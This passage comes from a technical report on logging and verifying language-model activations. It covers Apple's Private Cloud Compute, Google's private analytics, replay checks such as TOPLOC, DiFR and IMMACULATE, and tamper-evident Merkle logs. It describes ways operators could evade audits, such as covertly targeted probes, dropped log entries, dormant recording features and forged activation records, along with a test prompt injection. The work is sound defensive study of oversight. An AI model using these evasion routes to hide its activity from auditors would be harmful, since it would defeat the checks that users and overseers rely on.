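The published orders concern output logs, and there is no sign that the publishers asked for activations. They might have reason to request them in another case, because internal states could help show whether a model was reciting a memorised article. If the provider in the heart-tablet example faced such a lawsuit in the US, its year-old archive could become evidence, and the woman's vectors might be kept for years past their deletion date.

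The best protection for customers with a ZDR agreement is that a company can't preserve data it never recorded, but this protection isn't absolute. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to start saving visitor data that until then had existed only briefly in its servers' memory. Activations also exist briefly in a server's memory, so a judge could try to apply the same reasoning to them. Storage cost would be a strong objection to keeping a full record, but a much weaker one if the operator had already installed software that saves a single layer.

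## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and other servers built to limit what the operator can record

Outsiders usually can't check a company's promise that it doesn't record its customers' requests. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC), announced in 2024, so that they could. PCC handles requests too demanding for the model on a user's device, and the device sends them only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Google uses similar hardware to count how people use one of its apps without reading individual recordings. OpenAI began testing a private service for businesses in November 2026.

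The companies describe these systems mainly in terms of text. However, in *Private Cloud Compute*, the original description of the design, Apple promises that the servers keep no user data "in any form" once they have answered. The natural reading of this promise covers activations and scores as well as prompts and responses.

### How a device can check a server

Apple gives ordinary examples of how private data ends up in records. An update may add routine logging that accidentally captures sensitive text. An engineer may save thousands of requests while troubleshooting a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The end-to-end encryption used in messaging apps doesn't help, because the model needs the unencrypted request to answer it.

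Apple's solution depends on remote attestation. When a server starts, its security hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. Changing even one byte of the software changes the fingerprint. A phone can check the signature, look for the fingerprint on a public list, and send nothing if it isn't there.

Suppose a woman asks her iPhone to summarise an email about her divorce. On Apple's own hardware, the request goes through these steps:

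1. The phone decides whether its own model can do the job. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that proofreading stayed on the device, while summarising an email required PCC. The device doesn't tell the user which it has chosen, and no setting restricts it to the local model.
2. The phone presents a token proving that it may use the service. Apple signs these tokens without seeing their final form, so it can't later tell which user received which token.
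3. The load balancer suggests a small group of servers, without knowing who is asking.
4. The phone checks each server's attestation against the public log. It then encrypts the request so that only the servers that pass can decrypt it.
5. The request travels through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request, while Apple's servers can read the request but don't see the address.
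6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the summary.
7. The server's software deletes the data. When the server restarts, its security chip also replaces the encryption key for the disk, which makes anything left there unreadable.

The deletion in step 7 is a weaker protection than the encryption in step 4. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no mathematical method can force a server to delete a request it has read, so until the next restart, deletion depends on the software working correctly.

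PCC has also become more complicated since 2024. An updated table of contents for Apple's security guide, recorded by ConductAtlas, lists an agent that holds conversations over a lasting connection with "bounded cross-request state". Some data therefore remains available from one request to the next, but the table of contents doesn't specify whether it is text, key and value vectors, or both.

### What may leave a server

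PCC has no general-purpose logging, which on most servers lets any program write whatever its author chooses to a log. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave a server, and several layers of review are meant to catch user data included by accident. Apple also left out remote shells and interactive debugging tools, which would let an engineer inspect a running server.

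Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* names the program that filters outgoing logs, splunkloggingd, and makes its source code available. To export raw activations, Apple would presumably have to add a new kind of record and allow it through the filter, which would mean releasing new software with a new fingerprint.

A probe score would be easier to overlook because it is a single number, like a response time or an error code. A reviewer therefore has to find out what each permitted number means, as well as how much data leaves the server.

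Reviewers also need to check the settings that Apple can change while a server is running, which the updated guide covers. Apple's original rules forbid using such changes to widen staff access, but a release might already contain a dormant recording feature. If a setting could turn that feature on, doing so would not change the software's fingerprint. There is no evidence that PCC contains such a feature, but a reviewer would have to look for one.

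### Why PCC can't follow a chosen user

One of Apple's requirements is "non-targetability", which means that an attacker should be unable to target a particular user's data without attempting to break into the whole system. If an attacker secretly controls one of 1,000 servers and the load is evenly spread, that server handles about one request in 1,000. The attacker can't steer a chosen user's request to it, because the load balancer has no information about who sent each request. Apple also allows statistical checks of the load balancer's choices, which could reveal a suspicious pattern.

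The same measures prevent Apple from aiming a recording at one person. Many triggers used elsewhere would fail on PCC or break another of its rules:

| Trigger | Could a PCC server apply it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A named customer's account | No | The server doesn't receive an account name |
| A suspicious pattern across many requests | Only to a small extent | Different servers handle the requests, and Apple designed the tokens to hide who sent them |
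| A phrase or a probe score | Yes, if Apple added the software | The ban on keeping user data |
| A random draw | Yes, if Apple added the software | The ban on keeping user data |

The second row shows a safety drawback, because PCC would hide the repeated attempts that Anthropic's 30-day rule is meant to catch. Someone who sends 300 variations of a forbidden question to PCC would look much like 300 different people who each ask once.

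Non-targetability gives less protection against triggers based on content. A server that reads the divorce email could search for the husband's name, even without knowing who sent the request. Only the rules on deletion and logging prevent it from saving the match.

Apple controls abuse mainly by limiting how many requests each device can make. Dittmar and colleagues could make about 1,000 requests a day with one long-lived token, which the device uses to obtain single-use tokens. They once triggered a second limit by making 400 consecutive requests in a day, which disabled a token for one to two months. Neither limit requires Apple to read or keep a prompt.

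The researchers also found a gap in the anonymity. Each single-use token comes with an extra value that ties it to the device's long-lived token. Apple's source code implies that the server processing a request receives both tokens and this value, so it could tell that two requests came from the same device, though it would not learn the owner's name. Apple includes the long-lived token so that it can act against abuse in future. A per-device trigger could use the token for the same purpose, which would weaken non-targetability.

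### Google's noisy totals

Google's system helps the developers of Recorder, a voice-recording app for Pixel phones, learn whether people use it for reminders, business meetings or something else. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how the system does this without letting Google's staff read the transcripts. The phone uploads some transcripts if its owner has switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone", but the other people in a recorded meeting have no equivalent setting.

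The uploads go to trusted execution environments, hardware that isolates running code and data from the machine's own operator. A separate key service, also inside this hardware, controls who can decrypt them. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe what the phone checks before it uploads anything:

- The encryption key comes from the key service, and an unbroken chain of signatures leads back to that service's attested software.
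- The key service's software appears in a public log.
- The access policy appears in a public log too. This policy names the programs that may process the upload, sets the privacy parameters, and limits how many times Google may use the upload.

The phone then encrypts the transcript and attaches the policy. The key service gives the decryption key only to programs that the policy allows. The phone therefore needs to check only the key service, and the analysis can start after the phone has gone offline. Google can't reset the count of past uses by restarting the key service, because a restart would also destroy the keys.

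Inside the protected hardware, Google's small Gemma 3 4B model reads each transcript and assigns it a topic. The software clears the model's internal state after each upload. A second program counts the topics, adds random noise to the totals and releases them. The raw text, each transcript's topic and Gemma's activations stay inside the hardware.

The noise satisfies differential privacy, in which ε limits how much the totals can reveal about any one person. This version also has a second parameter, δ, a small allowance for failure. Lagzdin and Ramage report ε = 1 for each user but give no value for δ. Ignoring δ, the published totals can change the odds of any guess about a user by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular user had recorded a business meeting could become at most 73% sure.

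This is strong protection, and it reduces accuracy only slightly because one person hardly affects a large total. If each person counts towards one topic, a standard method adds noise with a typical size of about 1.4, which makes almost no difference to a count of 5,000 meetings. Rare topics can disappear, however. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) gives "alien encounter" as an example of a category that the system would hold back.

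However, the two descriptions of ε don't quite match. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as applying to each user, but Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The two are equivalent only if each user contributes one upload to a result. If ε = 1 applied per upload and someone contributed five, the factor for that person could reach e⁵, or about 148. Google plans to let the system group uploads by person and period.

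### An attack by the operator

Google's engineers assume that the operator itself may try to learn about one user. One attack they considered exploits the setting that limits how many topics one upload can count towards. The system sets this limit at the 83rd percentile of a sample of uploads, the value that about 83% of them don't exceed.

Suppose Alice's upload contains either the topic "normal" alone, or both "normal" and "embarrassing". The operator can't decrypt it, but can mix it with 99 fake uploads, 82 with one topic and 17 with two. When the system sorts all 100 by number of topics, Alice's is 83rd either way. The operator can then tell whether her upload includes "embarrassing" by whether the limit comes out as 1 or 2. Google prevents this by also adding noise to the percentile that sets the limit.

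Google thus protects individuals differently from Apple. An analyst at Google can ask the model almost any question, even one meant to single out a person, because the system releases only noisy totals. The access policy therefore doesn't have to specify the question, so a user who reads it can learn how Google will protect the answer but may not learn what the question is.

An investigator can't use noisy totals to examine a single conversation. The totals could show that a probe for cyberattacks fired on about 10,000 requests last week, but the investigator couldn't open any of them. The system is also still fairly small. Tandon reports that it processes up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch, on ordinary processors rather than GPUs.

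### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI's service, Private Inference, is the newest and least documented of the three. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on 25 November 2026 that some customers had begun testing it. According to the earlier Russian news report, it processes business requests in isolated hardware with verifiable access controls. It is part of the same package as Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for finding misuse without reading customers' text.

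The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the service works, who is testing it, when it will launch or what it will cost. The company is still acquiring more of the hardware it needs. Without technical details, outsiders can't tell whether customers' software checks a public log, who approves updates, or whether probe scores can leave the protected hardware.

| | Apple's PCC | Google's private insights | OpenAI's Private Inference |
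|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answering users' requests | Counting topics in recordings | Answering business requests |
| Checked before data is sent | The server's software is in a public log | The key service and access policy are in a public log | Not public |
| What may leave the hardware | The answer, and audited logs and metrics | Noisy totals | Not public |
| Can outsiders rebuild the software from source? | No | Yes, for the parts that affect privacy | Not public |

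### Someone still has to read the code

Attestation shows which software a server is running, but not whether that software records too much. If Apple released a version of PCC that saved one layer of activations from every request, the server would attest to it correctly, and phones would accept it as long as it was in the public transparency log. The protection depends on someone examining the release and objecting.

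Apple makes outside inspection easier than most companies do. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early review by a security firm, was based only on Apple's announcement. Researchers can now download each software release and run it on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. They can also modify it and test it with demonstration models. Apple pays up to $250,000 for finding a way to reach users' request data outside the protected system, and up to $50,000 for finding an accidental disclosure caused by a faulty configuration.

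But PCC's software is hard to inspect. Apple publishes the finished programs and only part of the source code, so a researcher has to work out what much of the software does from machine instructions. The builds aren't reproducible, so nobody outside Apple can compile the published source and confirm that it produces the same program. Google allows this check for every part of its system that affects privacy.

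Dittmar and colleagues showed why the difference matters by changing the tokens on their own devices and sending them to Apple's service. The service accepted a mixture of tokens from two Macs, although Apple's documentation described a check that should have rejected it. It accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times. It also accepted a long-lived token whose signature they had replaced with zeros, even though the published source code includes a check of that signature.

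These faults concern access to the service and didn't let the researchers read anyone's prompts. The researchers also found that the answers didn't depend on a user's earlier requests, which fits Apple's claim to store nothing, though a server could store requests without using them. More importantly, the running service differed from what a careful reader of the documentation and source code would have expected. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but it didn't change the checks.

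Auditors examine some of what outside researchers can't see. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes a report by Ernst & Young on the system that provisions PCC servers. The audit covered the year to April 2026 and used criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality. It can provide evidence about Apple's internal procedures, but it doesn't replace an inspection of each release.

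### Updates and physical access

Phones can accept a new PCC release as soon as its fingerprint is in the public log, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software. A release that recorded too much could therefore run for nearly that long before outside researchers could examine it. Users don't approve each update. Their phones check that the software is on Apple's list, but this doesn't establish that users consent to what it does.

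Someone with physical access to a server may be able to defeat protections that work against a remote attacker. To guard against this, Apple photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each server, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Google's engineers acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known weaknesses. In their system, the length of an encrypted upload or the time a program takes can also reveal something about the contents.

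Google's guarantee also assumes that the chip maker and the company running the service are independent and don't collude. That is plausible for Google, which relies on AMD's chips. Apple designs both the chips and the service, which runs in its own data centres, so a user who distrusts Apple can't rely on a separate chip maker.

This changed somewhat in 2026, when Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres with Nvidia and Intel hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that any component that could leak user data if compromised must have its software attested through at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a permanent public record of the machines. But it phased in the protections during a summer preview, so early users of the expanded service didn't have all of them.

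### Investigating an incident without a record

If a server keeps no records, investigators can't use it to reconstruct what went wrong. Apple now uses PCC for summaries and for agents that operate other software. If such an agent sent a private document to the wrong person, the user's device might still hold the request and the result, but the server would have no activations to help explain why the model did it. Investigators could rerun the model to recreate them only if someone had also kept everything the agent read during the task.

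OpenAI was able to test its new monitors on the Hugging Face break-in because it had kept a detailed record of its agents' activity. Under PCC's rules, nobody could run such a test on a customer's session. Apple gives up this ability in return for a simple rule that researchers can check. Any exception for incidents would need a precise limit, because an engineer dealing with an outage can easily justify recording more.

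### A published trigger for activations

Neither Apple nor Google describes a trigger that saves activations from users' requests. The following scheme, inferred from their designs, is one way an operator could build a trigger that outsiders could check. No company is known to use it.

1. **Publish the rule.** The operator writes a policy that names the model version, the layer, the probe, the threshold, what the server will save, who may read it and when the key expires. A fingerprint of the policy goes into a public log.
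2. **Let outsiders test it.** Researchers run the probe in a test environment like Apple's and measure how often it flags harmless conversations.
3. **Ask before sending.** The user's device checks both the server's software and the policy. If the user hasn't agreed to that policy, the device doesn't send the request.
4. **Enforce the limits in hardware.** The attested software accepts only the published policy. When the probe fires, it encrypts the record with a key that the key service will release only to the approved review process. A protected counter stops the recording after, say, 15,000 conversations a day.
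5. **Report the results.** The system publishes noisy totals of how often each trigger fired.

Logging a new layer, lowering a threshold or extending the retention period would require a new policy, and the device could ask the user again. This would be much better than a setting the operator can change in secret. The policy could also require a waiting period so that researchers could examine a trigger before it took effect, rather than up to 90 days afterwards.

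Publishing the probe would help attackers, who could adjust their prompts until the score fell below the threshold. The operator could instead publish only a fingerprint of the probe and show its weights to a few independent auditors. Users would have to trust the auditors, but they could still be sure the server was running the probe the auditors had examined. Early deletion would also be hard to prove. Cheu and colleagues concede that outsiders can't verify when their system's keys expire, because the operator supplies the clock.

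The hardest problem would be a probe that secretly targets one person. A policy could ban names and account numbers, but an operator could train a probe to recognise a particular journalist's subject matter and style, and its weights would look like any other probe's. The published totals would help a little, since a trigger that fires only three times a week across millions of conversations would be suspicious. But the operator could hide the target by training the same probe to respond to a common topic as well. To catch this, auditors would need to see the probe's training data and test it on a wide range of harmless writing. Attestation of the server alone wouldn't let them do either.

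## Checking that an activation record is genuine and complete

An attested server can prove which software it is running, but an investigator months later may have only a file of numbers and the operator's account of where they came from. If the investigator also has the conversation's text and the model, they can check the file by running the text through the model again and comparing the activations. Researchers have developed versions of this check that need little compute and work well in tests. Finding out whether the operator left records out is much harder, because a selective log has gaps by design.

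### What a replay needs

A replay requires the same weights, the same numerical precision, any steering that was active and the exact tokens, including any hidden instructions the operator placed before the user's message. If the operator updated the model in March, replaying a conversation from February requires the February version. A log entry can identify all these settings in a few dozen bytes.

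Replaying a conversation takes less time than generating it, because the model only has to read the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can often read three to five times as many tokens per second as they can write.

An operator that keeps the text and the old model therefore usually does not need stored activations. If it deletes either one, it can no longer prove that any activations it stored are genuine.

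### Why two honest runs differ

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1230 + 4 = 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and the same happens when it adds the second 4, so the result is 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

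*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study from Thinking Machines, traced such differences to the number of requests a server processes together. This batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, and GPU software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches. A user who asks the same question at noon and at midnight may therefore get slightly different activations. Engineers often blame the GPU's many cores instead, because they may finish their work in an unpredictable order, but a server normally produces exactly the same numbers when given exactly the same batch of requests.

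These differences can change the answer. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most likely token. The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

A replay avoids most of this problem because the investigator supplies the recorded tokens instead of letting the model choose new ones, so only small differences in the vectors remain. These differences can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised parts. The choice of parts can depend on other users' requests in the same batch, which the investigator won't have.

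Thinking Machines addressed this by making the GPU add numbers in a fixed order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The researchers had done little to optimise the software, so the slowdown may shrink. The fixed order also works only if the replay uses the same type of GPU and the same software version. An investigator who can't arrange this needs a check that tolerates small differences.

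### TOPLOC's fingerprints of the last layer

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check for customers who rent an open model from a company they don't fully trust. The company might secretly run a smaller model or add instructions to the prompt. TOPLOC requires it to send a short fingerprint of the model's activations with the answer.

1. After every 32 new tokens, the company takes the vector that leaves the last layer and finds the 128 numbers in it with the largest magnitude. Rounding affects these less than the small ones.
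2. It encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, a curve that passes through all 128 points.
3. The verifier runs the whole text through its own copy of the model and finds the 128 largest numbers in the same vector.
4. The verifier reads off the curve at those positions and compares the values.

The curve saves space because the verifier can work out the positions independently. With two points, the curve would be a straight line. If the largest numbers were 10 at position 3 and 18 at position 7, the line would be *y* = 2*x* + 4, and the company would send 2 and 4 instead of both positions and both values. For 128 points, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the last-layer vectors of 32 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B.

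The verifier separately compares each number's exponent, which gives its rough size, and its mantissa, which gives its digits. It rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

In the tests, this rule classified every case correctly. When the company and the verifier ran the same model on different GPUs or with different attention software, at most 28 exponents differed. When someone had added instructions to the prompt, such as a short command to praise tacos, at least 67 differed. With a different model, at least 125 differed.

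However, Ong and colleagues chose the limits after examining the errors in their own experiments, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be on fresh data. They also expect small changes to the prompt and light retraining of the model to be much harder to detect. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic was small. A customer might also search for unusual prompts that make an honest company fail the check.

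*INTELLECT-2* (2025) also describes a practical use of TOPLOC, in training a reasoning model on computers owned by many different people, who earned rewards for generating text. Validators used TOPLOC to check the work up to 100 times faster than the contributors could produce it. They could also limit their checks to a random sample, because contributors didn't know which pieces would be checked and risked a penalty for cheating.

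An operator could fingerprint the layer it logs in the same way. The fingerprint would reveal that the whole vector had been replaced, but not that only its small numbers had been altered, and a probe may also use those. Publishing the fingerprint also carries a privacy risk. It takes up about twice as much space as the 32 tokens of text, and anyone who has the model can use it to test guesses about what the user wrote.

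### DiFR and the random seed

TOPLOC can't establish that the model wrote the answer. A company could have a cheaper model write it, run the finished text through the expensive model once, and send a valid fingerprint. The activations would match the text, as they would if a person had made up the whole conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues address this with Token-DiFR, which checks how the model chose each word. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce it. In the common method that the researchers studied, the server adds random noise *g* to the model's score ℓ for each token and picks the token with the highest total:

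total = ℓ + *T* × *g*

*T* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose *T* is 1, the model gives "Queens" a score of 5.0 and "New" a score of 4.0, and the noise values are 0.2 and 0.9 respectively. Adding the noise gives totals of 5.2 and 4.9, so a server that follows the procedure writes "Queens". If the record has "New" instead, the gap is 0.3. A gap of 0.001 could easily come from rounding, but many large gaps mean that the server didn't follow the procedure.

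In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to detect a model with weights compressed to 4 bits, and usually between 1,000 and 5,000 to detect an 8-bit key-value cache. It also detected wrong seeds and a simulated bug that affected one token in 100. The operator only has to keep the text and the seed, so the method adds no work when the model generates an answer.

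A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations directly. The operator multiplies each vector *a* by a random matrix *P* that the verifier also knows. This shrinks thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving the distances between vectors. The verifier does the same with its recomputed vector *â* and measures the difference:

*d* = ‖*Pa* − *Pâ*‖

This method detected 4-bit compression after two tokens in the best cases and about four in a noisier model. It needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. But like TOPLOC, it can't show who or what wrote the text.

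Results were weaker when the verifier had to accept several types of GPU as legitimate. For one mixture-of-experts model, Token-DiFR's standard score could no longer reliably detect that the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0. Running the same model with another inference library produced differences as large as those from an 8-bit cache. Someone therefore has to decide which differences count as normal before any dispute arises, since an operator accused of tampering would want a broad definition.

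### IMMACULATE's audits of closed models

TOPLOC and DiFR both require the verifier to run the model, which outsiders cannot do if the weights are secret. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for the company to prove its honesty without revealing the weights.

The company first publishes a commitment to its model. While answering a request, it saves the output scores used to choose each token and, in a mixture-of-experts model, each expert. It also sends the user a commitment to these scores. The researchers estimate that the saved data takes about 1 kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models. That is roughly 250 times the size of the text, but the company can delete the data after a deadline if nobody asks for an audit.

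An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, receives an answer, and only then asks for proof. The company reruns the request at higher precision and proves how far the saved scores were from the recomputed ones. One measure of this distance is how much probability would have to move between tokens to make the two runs match. If one run gives two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1.

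For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in a genuine 16-bit run, 1.7% in an 8-bit version, and 11% when the researchers secretly substituted the much smaller Llama 3 8B. A single audit identified 42% to 99% of answers from a substituted model, depending on the model and the questions, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from an 8-bit version.

Such low rates can be enough when the auditor sends many requests. If a company cheats on 10% of requests and each audit catches 1% of the dishonest answers, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of catching it at least once is

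*n* = log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one honest answer in 100,000 would fail. They tested only thousands of requests, too few to measure such a rate, so they extrapolated from the most extreme results. They rely on a mathematical argument that the method detects overbilling for hidden reasoning tokens, and didn't test this. In their tests, the proofs ran inside Intel's protected hardware and took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer.

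Ong and colleagues consider purely mathematical proofs impractical because they require too much computation. They calculate that zkLLM, an earlier system that produces such proofs, would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

| Method | What the operator keeps | What it detects | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | A different model or a clearly altered prompt | Text from another source that the right model has read |
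| Token-DiFR | The text and the seed | Lower precision, wrong settings, faults in choosing tokens | Changes no larger than normal differences between GPUs |
| Activation-DiFR | A few numbers for each checked token | Lower precision, after very few tokens | Text from another source that the right model has read |
| IMMACULATE | About 1 kilobyte per token | A cheaper model or lower precision, over many audits | Cheating on a small number of chosen requests |

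All four methods are meant to catch companies that cut costs, not people who forge evidence. A forger with access to the real model could invent a question, let the model answer it with a proper seed, and save the genuine activations. The resulting record would pass every check in the table. To rule this out, an investigator needs something fixed at the time of the conversation.

### Finding a changed entry

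An operator can commit to a stored activation file by publishing its hash, a short value computed from the file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The hash only has to show that the file hasn't changed since the operator saved it, so it works even though a replay would give slightly different numbers. The investigator can then compare the file with a replay, allowing for those small differences.

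A log needs to protect the order of its entries as well as their contents. In a hash chain, each commitment covers the new entry and the previous commitment:

*C*ₙ = H(*C*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *X*ₙ)

Here *X*ₙ is the new entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

This example replaces the hash with a toy rule so that the arithmetic can be done by hand. Each new commitment is the remainder when 7 times the previous commitment, plus the new entry, is divided by 101. The chain starts from 0. The entries are four probe scores in hundredths, and someone later changes the second from 93 to 13 to hide an alarm.

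| Entry | Original score | Original commitment | Altered score | Recomputed commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 93 | 76 | 13 | 97 |
| 3 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 81 |
| 4 | 40 | 83 | 40 | 1 |

An auditor who recorded only the last commitment, 83, recomputes the chain, gets 1, and knows that someone changed the log. If the auditor had recorded all four commitments, they could also see that the first mismatch is at entry 2. The toy rule is easy to cheat, since also changing the last score from 40 to 21 would bring the final commitment back to 83. With a real hash function, finding such a correction is practically impossible.

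The chain protects the record only if someone other than the operator also holds a copy of the commitments. Otherwise, the operator could alter an entry and recompute everything after it without being detected.

Checking one entry in a long chain is also slow. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, use a Merkle tree instead, which combines hashes in pairs. For four entries:

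left = H(H(*X*₁) ‖ H(*X*₂))

right = H(H(*X*₃) ‖ H(*X*₄))

root = H(left ‖ right)

The operator publishes the root. To prove that *X*₂ is in the log, it shows the auditor *X*₂, the hash of *X*₁ and the value "right". The auditor combines them and checks that the result equals the published root. In a log with 80 million entries, such a proof was about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The auditor also doesn't have to see anyone else's entry, a considerable advantage if the entries concern private conversations.

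The root changes as the log grows, so Crosby and Wallach add a second kind of proof, which shows that a newer root still covers all the entries under an older one. Without this proof, an operator could replace the entries from some earlier date onward without being detected.

A 2009 logging prototype added 1,750 digitally signed entries per second. A service with 10 million conversations a day would need about 116 per second at one entry per conversation, so speed is not an obstacle.

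A hash of a short entry can reveal the entry. A 16-bit probe score, for example, has so few possible values that anyone could hash them all to find the one that matches. The usual solution, which Guo and colleagues also describe, is to hash the data together with a random number. When the retention period ends, the operator deletes the data and the random number. The hash stays in the log, but nobody can use it to recover the score.

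### Gaps that look innocent

A Merkle tree protects entries only once they are in the log. If a probe fires and the operator discards the record before logging it, the log's proofs still verify. A missing record could mean that the trigger never fired, that the server was overloaded, or that someone deliberately discarded the record. Crosby and Wallach avoid this problem by assuming that the party who creates an event submits it correctly and passes the resulting commitment to an auditor. In selective logging, the operator's software creates the event, and the user doesn't know whether one occurred.

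One partial remedy is to number every request and log a small entry for each, whether or not the trigger fired. The entry could contain the number, the score and a commitment to the text. Deleting an entry would leave a gap in the numbering, such as a jump from 4,017 to 4,019. At 100 bytes per entry, 10 million requests a day would take up a gigabyte of storage daily.

An operator can also use the tree to prove that a list of alarms is complete. Crosby and Wallach store a summary of the entries below each branch, such as the highest value, and include it in the hashes. With the four scores from the example, the left branch carries 93, the right branch 40 and the root 93. If an auditor asks for every score above 90, the operator opens the left branch and shows entry 2, but doesn't have to open the right branch because nothing in it exceeds 40. The same method lets an operator delete old entries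 and prove that none of them met the condition for being kept.

This proof depends on the log being accurate and complete. An operator can hide an alarm by entering a score of 13 instead of 93 at the start, or by answering a request without giving it a number. Receipts would help against unnumbered requests. If the server sent each user the request's number and a commitment with the answer, the user's device could later demand proof that the entry exists, and two users with the same number would reveal fraud.

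To check the scores, an auditor has to know exactly what the trigger was. If the operator committed to the trigger in advance, as in the published-policy scheme for attested servers, it can't claim after an incident that the threshold had been higher all along. Rounding still causes borderline cases. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a request that scored 0.8999 in live use might score 0.9001 in a replay. The policy should define a narrow band around the threshold in which either result is acceptable.

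A replay also needs the text, which selective logging discards for requests that didn't meet the trigger. For those requests, a false score may be impossible to disprove unless the user kept a copy of the conversation and the exact settings. The operator could keep a random sample of unflagged conversations for a few days so that auditors can check them, but it would then store more of the harmless conversations that selective logging is meant to discard.

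Auditors can avoid this by sending their own test requests. Because they know the text, they can work out in advance that it should set off the trigger, then ask for the record. If the operator drops 1% of such records at random, about 300 tests give a 95% chance of exposing at least one omission. This works against carelessness and an operator who hides a fixed share of its alarms. It fails if the operator suppresses the records of one important customer, because no test requests come from that customer's account. IMMACULATE has the same weakness, since it assumes that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of requests and can't tell auditors from other users. Customers who worry about their own records need to run tests from their own accounts.

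Outside witnesses can prevent the operator from showing different logs to different people. The operator sends each new root to several independent organisations, or publishes it where everyone sees the same value, and the witnesses compare what they received. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) notes that Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees in this way. Witnesses can confirm that a log existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since, but they can't detect a record that the operator never entered.

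Together, numbering, receipts, test requests and witnesses would make large-scale omission risky for an operator, but they would do little against the deliberate omission of a single record. They also can't reveal extra recording, because an operator could keep a secret archive alongside a consistent log. Attested servers protect better against this, as long as someone has inspected their software.

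### The wiretaps at Vodafone Greece

Intruders have secretly used recording functions built into an operator's equipment before. In 2004 and 2005, intruders listened to the calls of more than 100 people on Vodafone's mobile network in Greece, including the prime minister and senior officials. Telephone exchanges commonly have a built-in function that copies calls for the police when a court has approved it. The intruders installed software in Vodafone's exchanges that switched this function on for the numbers they chose and hid that it was running.

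Vodafone's exchanges contained the copying function, but the company wasn't using the separate system that normally manages it and records each authorised tap. Its staff therefore had no list of approved taps to compare with what the exchanges were doing. The company discovered the software only after it interfered with text message delivery. Vodafone then removed the software, and other records that might have helped investigators were also missing.

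The exchanges recorded speech rather than activations, and the case doesn't show that anyone has misused activation logging in this way. But an intruder who gained control of a language model server with capture software installed could similarly change what it records by editing a rule, without writing new recording software. The DMI-Lib paper, for example, describes no history of earlier rules, so an operator using the software as published might be unable to tell what it recorded last month or on whose instructions.

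### A log of changes to the trigger

An operator should keep a separate log of changes to the rules for what the system records. Each entry needs the old rule, the new rule, the time, who made the change, who approved it, the reason and an expiry date. Anthropic keeps a log of staff access, but it covers people who open stored conversations, not decisions about which conversations to store.

Suppose each stored activation file carries the version number of the rule that produced it. Version 7 records layer 20 whenever a probe's score exceeds 0.9. At 14:05 an engineer creates version 8, which also records everything from one customer's account. An auditor can then ask who approved version 8, and can treat any file from that account dated before 14:05 as suspicious unless its probe score exceeded 0.9.

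The change log should be on a different machine, under different administrators, because the Greek intruders controlled the equipment that would have shown what they were doing. The operator should send a cryptographic commitment to each new rule to outside witnesses before the rule takes effect. The log entry can stay private for a time if publishing it would warn a suspect. The capture software should also reject any rule without a matching log entry.

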